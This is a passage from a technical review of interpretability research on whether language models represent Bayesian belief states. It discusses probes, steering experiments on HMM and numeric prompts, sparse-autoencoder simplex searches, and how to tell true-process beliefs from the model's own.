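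A model reading such a prompt must infer both which HMM is producing the letters and which state that HMM is in. The KL divergence between the HMM's next-token probabilities and the model's fell over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. The probes used only the last 5,000 tokens. By then, an ideal observer who had to infer the HMM from the prompt would know it almost exactly and hold nearly the same belief as an observer who knew it from the start. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain any remaining difference between Q and P.

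The target was b_P, computed with the true matrices. At the best layer, held-out R² was between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM. Balcells and colleagues fitted a new probe for every sequence and chose the training positions at random. Since the hidden states change slowly, most test positions had training positions nearby with almost the same belief, which could inflate the score. They therefore also tried training on one continuous block and testing on the rest, and training on one sequence and testing on another from the same HMM. The median R² was 0.986 with random positions, 0.970 with blocks and 0.976 across sequences.

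Arch was the exception. On its slowest-changing version, R² for Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.88 with random positions to 0.64 with blocks and 0.74 across sequences. Balcells and colleagues suggest that 1,000 positions might cover too little of the belief geometry when the state changes so slowly, but they have not tested this.

### What a high score can come from

A probe might recover b_P even if the model had not inferred the HMM. To test for this, Balcells and colleagues also prompted the models with text from two simplified versions of each HMM. In one, every token is independent of the others, and in the other, each token depends only on the one before. They then used the activations to predict the belief that the full HMM would assign given the last few tokens, up to 20.

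For three of the four HMMs shown in detail, this worked surprisingly well. But a simpler process generated the text, not the full HMM, and a model that had correctly inferred the simpler process would not need to track the full HMM's belief. So some of the decodability must come from information about recent tokens that the activations hold regardless of which process generated the text.

The relevant measure is how much better the probe does on text from the full HMM. It did better for most parameter settings, and its advantage was larger where the full belief differed more from the belief under the simpler process, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.86. But in a wider search, Balcells and colleagues found settings of Mess3, Wing and Strata where the models predicted well and the probe had no advantage.

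In a second control, Balcells and colleagues took activations from a prompt generated by one version of a family, such as Wing, and trained probes to predict the beliefs of the other nine versions on the same text. Probes generally did worse on versions whose beliefs were harder to predict linearly from the true ones. But they scored notably higher on the other versions than the true beliefs alone could explain, so the activations also contain information that is not specific to the HMM in the prompt.

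This control comes closest to comparing b_P with b_Q, because it uses several belief states for the same text. But it lacks a target from the process that best matches the model's own predictions.

#### A belief that the next token does not reveal

The HMMs differ most clearly in the next-token control. The matrices for one version of Wing imply that states S₁ and S₃ each emit a 0 with probability 0.01, while S₂ emits a 0 with probability 0.397. The next-token distribution therefore determines the probability assigned to S₂, but not how the remaining probability is divided between S₁ and S₃.

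The division matters after a 0. If S₁ emitted it, the process moves to S₂, and the chance of another 0 is 0.397. If S₃ emitted it, the process moves to S₁, and the chance is 0.01. An optimal predictor must keep track of this difference for as long as the process emits 1s, though a transformer could instead recompute it from the earlier text when a 0 arrives.

For Wing and Strata, activations predicted the belief better than the true next-token probabilities or their logarithms. For most models, activations beat the next-token probabilities in only about half of the versions of Arch. For Mess3, no advantage was possible. The size of the advantage correlated closely with how much belief information the next-token probabilities lacked. This pattern is better evidence than any single R², because it's hard to see why a generic record of recent letters would produce it across so many HMMs.

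### Better information inside than at the output

Probes recovered the belief based on the whole prompt with high accuracy, but the models' predictions were less impressive. Balcells and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-9B with their baseline observer, which remembers only the last k tokens. In each family, the median k at which the two were equally accurate was between 3.4 and 4.7, although k reached 11 for one HMM. The smallest Gemma model did no better than an observer with a one-token memory on six of the ten Wing versions.

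These results can be compatible, depending on how long the hidden states last. If a network's activations contain only the belief based on the last k tokens, the best R² for the full belief is the variance of this short-memory belief divided by the variance of the full belief. This is because the short-memory belief is the average of the full belief over all possible earlier tokens. The table gives approximate values for the earlier two-state process.

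| Tokens remembered | R² if states last 10 tokens on average | R² if states last 100 tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

A probe score of 0.98 is evidence that the network remembers more than four tokens if states last 100 tokens, but not if they last 10. States in the Wing version above last 50 tokens on average, but its emissions are different, so the numbers in the table don't apply to it directly. Balcells and colleagues calculated how well the one-token process's belief predicts the true belief. Repeating this calculation with k set to match each model's output would show how much of the probe score a predictor with that accuracy could explain.

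There is also direct evidence that the models lose information on the way to the output. Balcells and colleagues trained a readout at each layer to reproduce the model's final prediction, without showing it the HMM's probabilities. In early to middle layers, the readout's predictions were nevertheless closer to those probabilities than the model's final prediction was. This answers the objection to their other readout, which they had fitted to the HMM's probabilities. Balcells and colleagues suggest that later layers might pull predictions back towards what is typical of ordinary text.

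Part of the gap could come from the accuracy measure, which compares distributions over the model's whole vocabulary. If a model gave the letters the right relative probabilities but reserved 2% for all other tokens, its KL divergence would still be 0.02 nats. Such a model tracks the HMM perfectly while leaving some probability for the sequence to end or change. Removing the other tokens and rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 would show how often this happens.

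In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on 75 HMMs with prompts of up to 4,096 tokens. The models' predictions generally approached those of an observer who knows the HMM, but no standard algorithm matched the models in every setting. In one setting with noisy tokens and slowly changing states, a model matched, by position 64, the performance of a simple predictor that learns from the prompt how much weight to give each of a few recent tokens. They conclude that language models learn approximations with a limited window even where a longer memory would lower the loss.

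That seems to contradict Balcells and colleagues, who conclude that the models approximate optimal Bayesian prediction, but the two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. Both groups found outputs that resemble those of a short-memory predictor in at least some settings, and both could decode b_P from the activations. They disagree about which of these two findings describes the models' computation.

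### Looking for the state of a candidate algorithm

Dai and colleagues came closest to using a model-relative target. They first compared the outputs of language models with those of several algorithms, then searched Qwen3-1.7B for the internal states of the algorithms that matched best. Their choice of target therefore depended partly on what the models predict, not only on the HMM in the prompt.

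To test causal use, they replaced activations from one history with activations from another and recorded whether the output moved to the prediction implied by the second history. In the slow, noisy setting, the state of an algorithm that uses only the last token was easy to decode, but inserting it had almost no effect. Inserting the state of the predictor with a four-token window had a much stronger effect.

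Dai and colleagues define the four-token predictor's state as its next-token logits. Every language model must produce such logits, so changing them should change the output whatever algorithm the model runs. The comparison favors this predictor over the other candidates as a description of Q's next-token predictions, but it doesn't show that the model holds a belief about the longer future.

#### When a transplant misses the true prediction

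One result depends heavily on the choice between P and Q. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered b_P well, but interventions failed completely, even when Dai and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector at the current position. They interpret this to mean that the model contains information it does not use.

At the last layer, however, that replacement must give exactly the output that the model produces for the second history, because the next-token prediction depends on nothing else. If that output misses the HMM's prediction, the model would also have missed it on the second history without any intervention. Q differs from P, as expected from a model that Dai and colleagues say performs suboptimally.

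Scoring the intervention against the model's own output for the second history would separate the two problems. A complete replacement at the last layer would then succeed by definition. Failure at an earlier layer would mean that later layers did not use the inserted information, overwrote it, or recovered the original information from other positions.

### Steering towards the true belief

Balcells and colleagues also scored their interventions against the HMM's predictions. They pushed the activations at the last one, five or ten positions towards two kinds of target belief. The first was based on the actual prompt with a different ending at those positions. The second was based on a completely different sequence, so it contradicted the text the model could still read through attention.

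Both kinds moved the output towards the target's prediction, and worked best in the last third of the layers. In some cases the changed output matched the inserted belief's prediction more closely than the unmodified model's output matched the prediction for the real text. This fits the evidence that the models lose information between the belief and the output, since inserting a clean copy of b_P can correct some of the error.

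Changing beliefs in earlier layers often had no lasting effect, because later layers restored the original prediction. They may have done this by recomputing the belief from other positions, which were left unchanged.

To separate the belief from the next-token prediction, they also moved the belief in a direction that leaves that prediction unchanged. For Wing, this means shifting probability between S₁ and S₃. Changes made in the last half of the network remained readable in later layers. Outside the Gemma models, these changes also behaved differently from random changes of the same size. But a change can persist in the activations without affecting any later prediction.

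Wing allows the same kind of test as Zero-One-Random. After shifting the belief from S₃ to S₁, a researcher could append a 0 and measure the probability the model gives to another 0. If the model uses the inserted belief, this probability should rise from near 0.01 towards 0.397. The same test without intervention would estimate how belief under Q is divided between the two states. If b_P strongly favors S₁ but the model gives another 0 a low probability, Q has a different belief or a different rule for what follows.

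### Which generative model?

The abstract by Balcells and colleagues describes approximately optimal prediction "over a context-inferred generative model", while the introduction describes it as "over the ground-truth generative process". These are different targets. If the model inferred slightly wrong parameters from the prompt, optimal prediction under its inferred process would give b_Q. The experiments measured only agreement with b_P, so they directly support the introduction's wording. They support the abstract's wording only to the extent that the inferred process resembles the true one.

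A researcher could compute the missing target from data of the kind they already collected. The steps would be:

1. Take the model's next-token probabilities over the last 5,000 positions and rescale them to cover only the letters in use.
2. Find the HMM in the same family whose predictions come closest to them, and check it on longer continuations.
3. Run the belief update with that HMM on the same text to get an approximate b_Q.
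4. Fit probes for b_P and b_Q at each layer and test both on the same held-out positions.

If b_Q scored higher in the middle layers, this would support the abstract's wording, because the network would be tracking the process it had inferred, including the errors in that inference. If b_P scored higher, the network would contain more accurate information than its predictions reflect. That would agree with the readout results and suggest that the errors arise late in the network.

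If the two scores were the same, the two beliefs might be too similar to separate. Researchers can check this in advance by regressing one belief on the other. An R² of 0.99 would leave almost no difference for the probes to detect. Mess3 is also a poor process to start with, because a probe for b_Q would probably succeed near the output regardless of how the network works.

The fitted HMM might not describe Q well. If a short-memory predictor matched the outputs better, its state would be the better target. The second step therefore needs longer continuations, which can reveal a memory limit or an extra state even when the fit to the next token is good.

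### Inferring a mean and a spread

Researchers have also prompted models with data from processes other than HMMs. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched that distribution.

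Activations for different means lay along a smooth curve. Linear classifiers distinguished nine means from 300 to 700, with accuracy rising from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The classifiers were trained to predict the true mean used to generate the numbers, rather than a probability distribution over means. This difference matters little once the prompt is long. With a standard deviation of 100, the average of 100 numbers typically misses the true mean by about 10, while neighboring means in the test were 50 apart. An ideal observer would be almost certain of the mean by then, and a model that predicts well should be too. The true mean, b_P and b_Q then all give the same answer, so the result concerns how the model represents different conclusions rather than uncertainty between them.

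The smoothness of the predictions is evidence about Q. Sarfati and colleagues point out that the model predicted a bell curve from 100 numbers, which are too few to trace one out. They conclude that the model starts with a bias towards normal distributions. An observer without this bias would need more data to predict a bell curve, so the data-relative belief depends on whether the researcher assumes that the ideal observer already knows the shape of the distribution.

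#### A target halfway between two beliefs

Sarfati and colleagues also steered activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. When they moved in a straight line, the output at the halfway point had a mean near 500 but too large a spread. Following the curve kept the spread closer to the original 100. They take this as evidence that straight-line steering leaves the set of valid beliefs.

But a point halfway between two beliefs could also represent indecision. An observer who thinks that 300 and 700 are equally likely means predicts numbers with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Under the belief theory, the midpoint represents this state if the network stores the probabilities of the two means linearly. The spread alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. An output with two peaks would suggest indecision, while one broad peak would suggest something else.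 Sarfati and colleagues chose a single bell curve at 500 as their target, which is only one of the possible states between the two beliefs.

#### When the numbers change

In another test, the mean of the input numbers switched from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The predicted mean moved quickly to 700, while the spread first widened and then took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an ideal observer who assumes the distribution never changes. By their formulas, that observer would predict a mean of about 392 and a standard deviation of about 196 after 300 of the new numbers.

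The model doesn't follow this rule. It also responded faster to later changes when the list switched back and forth several times. An observer who expected occasional changes would also drop old numbers sooner, so the comparison rules out only one data-relative belief. Gupta and colleagues' study of coin flips has the same ambiguity.

### A test that uses only the model's predictions

Some properties of Bayesian prediction need no P at all. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) approaches the question through one of them, the martingale property. Suppose an observer believes that items come independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The observer should then give the next item and the one after it the same probabilities:

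Q(next item is x | h) = Σ_y Q(y | h) Q(next item is x | h, y).

The right-hand side is the observer's prediction for the item after next, averaged over every possible next item y. New data can change the prediction, but the observer can't expect it to change in a particular direction. Since every term comes from the model, a researcher can check the equation without knowing what produced the prompt.

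If the equation fails, the model's belief is not a Bayesian belief about something fixed, such as the bias of one coin, but it may still be a Bayesian belief about something that changes. In the two-state example with a persistence of 0.7, after a single 1, the chance that the next token is a 1 is 0.572, while the chance that the token after next is a 1 is 0.529. The equation fails because the hidden state can change, even though every update follows Bayes' rule.

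Passing the test also does not prove that the model has such a belief. Suppose a predictor keeps running totals of heads and tails, starting at one each, and halves both before adding each new flip. It initially gives heads a probability of 0.5. After one flip it gives 0.75 or 0.25, which average to 0.5, and the equation holds at every later step too. But it gives heads a probability of 0.375 after heads then tails and 0.625 after tails then heads, although the order should make no difference for a fixed coin. Researchers would therefore also have to test the effect of order.

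### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* describes a way to keep P known while using text closer to normal prose than lists of letters and numbers. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote 400,000 short documents while the researcher pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The direction, which is the hidden variable, stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbors on a ring. A much smaller student model, with 110 million parameters, then trained on the text without seeing the directions.

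To calculate an exact belief about the direction, one has to know how likely each token was under each direction. The researcher could get this from the teacher, because the teacher recomputed its earlier activations without steering before writing each new token. The next token therefore depended only on the visible text and the current direction. The belief in direction j after token x is

b′(j) ∝ Σᵢ b(i) Tᵢⱼ Teacherⱼ(x | text so far),

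where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from direction i to direction j, and Teacherⱼ is the teacher's next-token distribution under direction j. This is the HMM update rule, except that the token probabilities also depend on the earlier text.

The student's P is therefore the steered teacher's Q, and a belief computed from the teacher's predictions served as the data-relative target for the student.

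The best probe reached an R² of 0.49. The direction it rated most likely was correct 57.7% of the time. A random guess would be correct 12.5% of the time, and the exact belief 76.2%, which is the highest average accuracy any reader of the text could achieve.

The score of 0.49 is hard to interpret without knowing how well the student predicts. A small student might learn only a rough version of each direction's effect, and then hold a belief that is correct under its own rougher process. One could measure the difference between P and the student's Q exactly, because the teacher's probabilities and the belief together give P's next-token distribution. If Q were far from P, a low score against b_P would be expected. If Q were close to P, the student would be more likely to store the belief nonlinearly or spread it over several positions.

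#### A student of a different process

The most useful comparison is with a control student trained on text with the same eight directions and the same persistence, but in which the direction could change to any other, not only to a neighbor. On documents from the ring process, the control's activations reached an R² of 0.41 against the ring process's belief, 0.08 below the first student's. Most of the first student's score could therefore come from recognising the directions rather than from knowing how they change. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* attributes the remaining 0.08 to learning the ring. This explanation is supported by the two students' almost identical scores before the first change of direction in each document, where knowledge of the ring does not help.

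Separate evidence suggests that the first student learned it. When the researcher averaged the activations for each direction before the first change, the eight averages fitted a circle better in the ring's true order than in any of the other 2,519 orders. The true order had no such advantage in the control student. The circle explained only 38% of the variation between the averages, and the researcher did not test whether the student uses the circle.

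The control student could also be used to compare P with Q, which the study didn't do. For the same document, one can compute one belief from the ring process and another from the process with free jumps. When the direction changes, the ring process gives each neighbor a probability of 0.025, while the free process gives it about 0.007. The ratio of 3.5 corresponds to about 1.25 nats of evidence. The paper estimates that each token supplies 0.05 to 0.1 nats, so after a change, knowing the ring would provide about as much evidence as reading 13 to 25 tokens.

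If each student tracks the process it learned, a probe on the first student should fit the ring belief better than the free-jump belief, and a probe on the control student should fit the free-jump belief better. For the control student reading ring documents, the free-jump belief would approximate b_Q and the ring belief would be b_P. This reversal would show that the activations follow the process the network learned, even when a different process generated the text.

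## Looking for belief states in ordinary text

Researchers don't know the process that generates ordinary text, so they can't use it to compute a target belief. They can instead search the model's activations for a shape that beliefs would form, or question the model and use its answers as the target.

### A search for triangles

The possible beliefs over three hidden states form a triangle, and those over four form a tetrahedron. Both shapes are simplices. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for simplices in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, without specifying what the corners should mean.

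The search uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features. This SAE has 16,384 of them, and about 68 are active at a typical token. Levinson then took four steps:

1. Group the features whose directions lie close to a shared low-dimensional subspace. Levinson did this twice, with 512 groups and with 768.
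2. At each token in a sample of web text, add up the contributions of one group's features and ignore the rest of the activation vector.
3. Fit simplices with two to seven corners to the resulting points. This gives each point mixture coordinates, which are weights on the corners that sum to 1.
4. Keep the groups where the fit stops improving much after three or more corners.

Levinson excluded shapes with only two corners, because a line segment is no different from an ordinary linear feature.

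Thirteen clusters remained, eleven triangles and two tetrahedra, with 4 to 26 features each. As a control, Levinson divided the features into random groups of the same sizes, and only three of these groups passed the same screening. Levinson takes this difference as a sign that the real clusters have low-dimensional structure. They probably do, but the first step selects for such structure whether or not the features have anything to do with beliefs.

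Levinson also tried the method on a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once, three versions of Mess3 and two of the Bloch Walk. The method found a separate cluster for each process. Held-out R² for the known beliefs ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. This is a respectable result on a hard task, since the transformer predicted the next token correctly only 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. But the figures come from the best of many settings, and Gemma's beliefs aren't known, so they can't be used to choose the best setting there.

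A search for simplices can also miss beliefs that lie in other convex sets. *Simplex progress report July 2025* (2025) describes such sets, including the disc of the Bloch Walk.

### The tiling problem

A simplex of features does not necessarily represent a belief. Each feature could respond to a different region of some variable, such as the formality of the text, so that together they cover its whole range. The SAE's training can encourage this. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points from a circle, whose loss was slightly lower when they covered the circle with more features, each active less often.

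For the main test, Levinson assumes that under tiling, the best single feature predicts as well as the whole cluster. For each cluster, Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities under Gemma varied most. One regression predicted each log-probability from the mixture coordinates, and others predicted it from each feature alone. A cluster passed if, across the 50 tokens, the coordinates had a significantly higher held-out R² than the best feature. Levinson ran the test on samples near the corners, where one weight dominates, and in the interior, where the weights are more even.

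Five of the 13 clusters passed at least one version, and two passed both. The table gives the share of the 50 tokens for which the coordinates did better.

| Cluster | Features | Near corners | Interior | Proposed meaning of the corners | Confidence in that meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | Content words, function words, specialized vocabulary | Low |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | Syntactic complexity | Medium |
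| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | Grammatical person | Medium |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | Syntactic role | Medium |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | Grammatical person and complexity | Low |
| Three null clusters | 17–51 | 0–22% | 0% | – | – |

Levinson writes in the text that no null cluster passed either version, but in the caption of the results table that one passed on interior samples. The table's rows support the text, since the coordinates of all three null clusters lost on every token on interior samples, with p-values of 1.00. The caption is probably a mistake, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

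However, three null clusters are a small control group. Even if real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would fall among the 13 real clusters 29% of the time. The p-values for individual clusters, some below 10⁻¹⁵, do not solve this problem. They are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent, but the tokens' log-probabilities come from the same positions in the text and probably rise and fall together.

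The comparison is also uneven. A triangle's mixture coordinates contain two free numbers and a single feature contains one, which favors the coordinates. But Levinson picked the best feature separately for each token, which favors the features, especially in large clusters. The null clusters are larger on average than the real ones, so their coordinates were compared against more features. A fairer test would use null clusters of matching size and compare the coordinates with the best pair of features.

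#### How tiling can pass the test

A pass does not rule out tiling, although Levinson concludes that it does. Suppose three features mark three equally common kinds of text, A, B and C, and exactly one is active at a time. A token's log-probability is −3 in A, −2 in B and −1 in C. The features for A and C each explain 75% of the variance, and the feature for B explains none. The mixture coordinates identify the kind of text exactly, so they explain 100%. That is more than any single feature explains, even though every text belongs wholly to one kind.

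Cluster 768_596 fits this pattern. Its coordinates did well near the corners, but their average R² on interior samples was −0.003, no better than guessing the mean.

Passing the test on interior samples is stronger evidence, because sharp categories would put few samples there, but it still does not establish a belief. Two graded properties, such as formality and sentence length, could both affect a token's probability, and two coordinates would then predict that probability better than one feature. Levinson raises a similar possibility for 512_181, whose 26 features might combine several overlapping distinctions.

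#### What the test measures

The test is model-relative because all the log-probabilities come from Gemma. A pass shows that the coordinates carry information about Q, however well or badly Gemma predicts web text. Coordinates from the final layer would be guaranteed to carry some of this information, so testing a middle layer is more meaningful.

However, the target covers only the next token, so as with Mess3, a network could pass the test by representing next-token probabilities and nothing about the longer future.

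### What the corners are called

Names such as "grammatical person" add a claim about the text. Levinson obtained them by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 propose descriptions of each corner over 20 rounds and having Qwen-2.5-72B try to match held-out text to the descriptions.

Only cluster 512_17 had corners with high-confidence names (instructional text, promotional text and metadata), but it failed both versions of the prediction test. Cluster 512_181 had the clearest predictive advantage, but the names for its corners were low-confidence.

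The names also may not match descriptions of the individual features. In 768_596, the corners supposedly stand for third, first and second person. GPT-4o-mini had separately described the features that dominate these corners as code-related terms, references to non-profit organizations and charitable donations, and conversational expressions. Both sets of descriptions could be partly right, since a charity's appeal might use "we", but neither follows from the prediction test.

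A plausible description is weak evidence even for a single feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In many settings, automatic explanations of the SAE features scored about as well as those for trained transformers. Running Levinson's whole procedure on a randomly initialized Gemma would show how many named simplices the procedure finds in a network that has learned nothing.

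#### Steering towards a named corner

Levinson also pushed Gemma's activations towards a corner, let the model continue the text, and asked Qwen whether the continuation matched that corner's description. This test depends on the descriptions, so Levinson used only real clusters where Qwen could recognize at least two corners in ordinary text, by a fairly lenient standard. Eight of the 13 qualified, including only one of the five that had passed the prediction test.

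The scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419 for the real clusters and from 0.150 to 0.358 for the null clusters. Only cluster 768_596 scored higher than the best null cluster. Levinson considers it the strongest functional evidence because it also passed the prediction test near the corners. But if real and null clusters did not differ, a real cluster would have the highest of the 11 scores 73% of the time.

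The second-person corner, one of this cluster's three, is also doubtful. Qwen's score for recognizing second-person text was only 0.069, although 8,258 of the 10,536 near-corner samples were closest to that corner. Levinson suggests that it may be a common default state and calls it a phantom vertex. The clearest steering effects were between the first-person and third-person corners. Without the second-person corner, the cluster is a line between two corners, the shape that Levinson had excluded from the search.

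### The emotions of a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) chose six emotions in advance and used the model's ratings of them as targets. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short synthetic stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. The target was the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one and divided by 10.

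They then fitted linear probes to activations from the story without the question. On new stories, the typical error was about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. How good this is depends on how much the ratings vary. It corresponds to an R² of 0.91 if their standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.44 if it is 0.12.

These targets are model-relative, so if Llama rates a sad story as happy, the happiness target is high. But they are ratings, not probabilities of hidden states. *Stories in Space* defines a belief state as a probability distribution over a space of concepts, while the experiment keeps only the average rating for each emotion, which doesn't show how uncertain the model is. The happiness target is 0.5 whether the model puts all its probability on a rating of 5 or splits it equally between 0 and 10. The six ratings also need not sum to 1, because a story can be both happy and surprising.

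Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a shorter account of the research, says the answers probably reflect what the model really believes, because the probes work without the question. This shows that the information needed for the answers is available before the question is asked, but not that the model uses it to predict the rest of the story.

#### The geometry of the ratings

Bigelow and colleagues reduced the ratings and the activations to two dimensions and compared the distances between emotions in each. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92. The distances from the ratings also had a correlation of 0.93 with those from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for pleasantness and energy. Six emotions give only 15 distances, but the match supports using human names for these directions.

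However, this geometry of concepts describes which emotions are similar, while a belief geometry describes which probability distributions over emotions the model can reach. A control set of arbitrary concepts, including animals and magic, had a distance correlation of 0.71 and a probe error of 0.11. Bigelow and colleagues attribute some of the structure in this set to accidental links, since stories with animals often have talking animals and therefore magic. Decodable ratings and similar distances can thus arise without a unified set of concepts.

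The researchers also describe a story as a smooth path through the space. We would expect some smoothness anyway, because the text up to one sentence is nearly the same as the text up to the next. The activations also encode how far the story has progressed. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* describes a related problem, in which traces of the previous state bring neighboring states closer together and can produce a ring by themselves.

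#### Changing the rating

Bigelow and colleagues changed the model's ratings by adding directions to its activations. Directions taken from the probes had no lasting effect when added at a single layer, because later layers corrected the change, but they worked when added across several layers. Another direction, the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of stories, worked at a single layer. It affected other emotions less than the probe directions did, but its maximum effect on the intended emotion was smaller.

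Steering towards sadness also raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness. The distances between emotions partly predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65, but distances between the arbitrary concepts did not. This is good evidence that the directions affect the ratings and that related emotions share some directions. But the ratings were answers to the same kind of question that had supplied the targets. To test whether the model uses the state to predict ordinary text, one would steer the model in the middle of a story and check whether the continuation changes.

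### Beliefs or features?

Tiling does not rule out real geometry. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that SAE features for Llama-3.1-8B divide continuous concepts, such as years and days of the week, into overlapping regions. Steering smoothly from one day to another also changed the model's output smoothly, so the underlying shape is not just a product of the SAE. Individual features in Levinson's toy model also covered different parts of Mess3's known belief triangle.

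The same study gives reason to doubt the first step of Levinson's search. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of grouping features from three known shapes. Grouping features by similarity of direction did not put those of the same shape together. Grouping features that tend to be active together worked better. They did not test Levinson's subspace method, but it also relies only on directions, so it could miss genuine belief geometries.

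The dispute is therefore about whether the coordinates are probabilities of exclusive hidden states or measures of how strongly certain properties are present. Sarfati and colleagues could construct a probe for a mean of 350 from the probes for 300 and 400, which would not work for unrelated categories such as cats and dogs. This smoothness does not settle the dispute, because a property like temperature is also continuous without being a belief.

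*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that helps predict a model's actions. It points out that this number has the usual meaning of a belief only if one restricts how it can affect actions. Probability theory supplies several such restrictions for belief states.

If the coordinates are probabilities, a token's probability at an interior point should be the weighted average of its probabilities at the corners. Suppose the token has a probability of 0.2 at one corner and 0.002 at another. A belief split evenly between the two corners implies a probability of 0.101. If two properties instead contributed equally to the log-probability, the result would be about 0.02. The rest of the context must stay fixed, so it would be best to run this test by intervening on the coordinates. Even if the fitted coordinates distort the belief, the weight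 inferred from one token should still correctly predict the probabilities of others.

A feature that represents a belief should update by the right amount after each token. If the hidden state persists, a token that is ten times as likely at one corner as at another should multiply the odds of the first corner against the second by ten, so an even belief would become 0.91 to 0.09. A researcher can estimate the likelihoods from the model's own predictions near the corners, so this test doesn't require P. There is no reason to expect a feature that only records recent words to change by the right amount.

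Balcells and colleagues could change a belief without changing the next-token prediction because they knew the HMM. For ordinary text, a researcher would have to find pairs of contexts with the same next-token distribution but different coordinates, then check whether the model's longer continuations differ as the coordinates imply.

More recent work on belief geometry has gone back to processes whose hidden states are known, such as the interacting agents that Ehrlich and colleagues studied. Levinson argues that progress on ordinary text requires datasets with reliable labels for positions in the simplex, and that such datasets don't yet exist.

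For some names, such as those for grammatical person, the model's own continuations could provide those labels. Once a sentence contains "I", the first person is visible, and a feature that responds to it need not express any uncertainty. But an opening such as "It had rained all night" leaves open whether the narrator will use "I" or "she". If 70 of 100 continuations sampled from Gemma are in the first person, the model-relative belief in the first person is about 0.7. A researcher could repeat this for several hundred openings and check whether the position between the first-person and third-person corners, measured before the continuation begins, predicts these proportions. If the coordinates only described the grammar of the text already read, they should not improve on predictions made from that grammar alone.

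## Explaining a failed probe

If the position between two of Gemma's corners did not predict how the model continues a text, a researcher would still have to find out why. The same question arises whenever a probe fails, and it is easiest to study when the researcher knows the true process. Suppose a researcher computes b_P from such a process, fits a linear probe and gets a low held-out score. There are four main explanations:

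- The network lacks the information. It may never have learned to track the hidden state, or it may have discarded what it knew.
- The network has the information in a form or place that the probe cannot read. It could store log-odds instead of probabilities, keep separate beliefs about separate parts, or spread the belief over several layers.
- The network holds a belief about a different process. A probe for b_Q would then succeed.
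- The target is wrong. The researcher may have used the true hidden state instead of a belief about it, a presentation with a detail that has no bearing on the future, or the belief of an observer who sees more than the network does.

A probe's success depends on the probe as well as the network. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original does, but finding the topic without the key would take an enormous amount of work. They therefore measure information relative to a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones. If a linear probe scores low, another kind of probe might still do better.

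### Building both targets

A researcher can narrow down the explanations in three steps:

1. Compare the model's predictions with P's, for longer continuations as well as the next token. If they match closely, the network must have the information in some form, possibly spread across positions, and the fault lies with the probe or the target. (The exception is a hidden state that barely affects the tokens, which a model can ignore at almost no cost.) If they don't match, all four explanations remain possible.
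2. Compute b_P from the known process and b_Q from one fitted to the model's outputs, then fit a probe to each at every layer, as in the test proposed above for HMM prompts. Do the same with the untrained network.
3. Find the histories where the two targets disagree, and compare the probes there.

The last step is necessary because the two targets usually agree too closely for an overall score to separate them. In the two-state example, where the true persistence is 0.9 and the model assumes 0.7, b_Q alone predicts b_P with an R² of 0.89 over all three-token texts. The table shows where the remaining 0.11 comes from. Each row also covers the text with its 0s and 1s swapped, which changes a belief b to 1 − b.

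| Text | Share of texts, with mirror image | b_P | b_Q | Best linear prediction of b_P from b_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 45% | 0.862 | 0.652 | 0.815 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 19% | 0.772 | 0.640 | 0.789 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 16% | 0.702 | 0.596 | 0.699 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 19% | 0.547 | 0.426 | 0.346 |

The beliefs are furthest apart after 1, 1, 1, but this difference hardly affects a linear probe, which can stretch b_Q away from one half to bring it close to b_P. After 1, 1, 0 the beliefs lie on opposite sides of one half, so stretching moves b_Q further from b_P. The history 1, 1, 0 and its mirror image account for 88% of the variance in b_P that b_Q leaves unexplained. A researcher should therefore regress one target on the other and pick the histories with the largest residuals, not the largest raw differences.

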